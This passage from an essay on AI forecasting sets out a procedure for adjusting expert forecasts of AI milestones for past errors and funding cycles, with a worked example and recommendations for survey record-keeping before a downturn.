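Where Kokotajlo's social and political forecasts were wrong, he expected AI to have a larger effect than it did. AI Digest's respondents made a similar error about public concern. This is some reason to lower forecasts of AI's political effects, but only slightly, because Nardo says politics was dormant until mid-2026, and errors from a quiet period may be a poor guide to a turbulent one.

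The same caution applies to forecasts of the funding cycle itself. When the next winter comes will depend partly on credit, competition and public opinion, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores is not by itself a reason to give a forecaster extra weight on that question.

### A procedure

1. Write down who made the forecast, when, what kind of event it concerns, and whether it assumes that funding will continue.

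2. Find scored forecasts by the same kind of source about the same kind of target. Use only questions whose deadlines have passed, and give more weight to recent ones. The window should not be too short, because weights estimated from a few errors become very noisy, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out.

3. Calculate the average ratio of actual to forecast wait, or the average score error for benchmarks, and correct for part of it. The weight should be low if the errors come from another boom or from one shared surprise.

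4. Average the corrected forecasts within each kind of source, then average the groups equally. Otherwise a survey of 1,580 researchers will swamp everyone else. Aiolfi and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts in this way, and warn that simple averages stop working well if poor forecasts dominate the pool. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting AI experts against superforecasters, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

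5. Leave out any further correction for the phase unless the forecasts come from a different phase than the scored ones. If they do, use the cautious formula.

6. Widen the range, and add an explicit chance of a funding cut.

Suppose surveyed researchers expect a software milestone in four years, at the end of 2030, but similar milestones have recently taken 60% of the time such researchers expected. A full correction would shorten the wait to 2.4 years. Because the record covers only one boom, the user might judge that it deserves a weight of one half, between ignoring it and correcting fully. The wait is then multiplied by √0.6, or 0.77, which gives about 3.1 years and moves the central date to January 2030. If the user also sees a 20% chance of a funding cut that would double the wait, the range should extend to at least early 2033.

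### Records to keep before the next downturn

The 2025 panel could provide the missing comparison of the same people's forecasts in a boom and in a winter, if its funders keep paying for it after interest in AI fades. The organisers should also keep questioning members who leave the field, because Capistrán and Timmermann found that forecasters joining and leaving a survey can make estimated weights much less accurate.

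Some of today's questions will be useless by then. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. AI has almost reached the ceiling on FrontierMath, so a forecaster in 2029 will have hardly any room to be wrong about it. Measures without a ceiling, such as task length, revenue or robotaxi rides, are more likely to be useful in both phases.

Organisers should also ask for conditional forecasts, for example when AI will reach a milestone if spending on computing halves by 2029, and when it will if spending keeps growing. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because they are more useful to decision-makers. Such questions would also distinguish forecasters who misjudge the technology from those who only fail to foresee a funding cut.

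Someone has to define a downturn in advance, preferably as a specified fall in investment or research budgets. An independent group should also archive company heads' dated statements and publish individual forecasts so that researchers can estimate how strongly their errors are correlated.

Researchers could also get more observations without waiting decades, by studying booms and slumps in separate branches of AI and in other technologies. The self-driving slump came while funding for language models was rising fast, so at least some of these cycles are partly independent. With the variances used above, eight independent cycles would double the weight from one third to two thirds.
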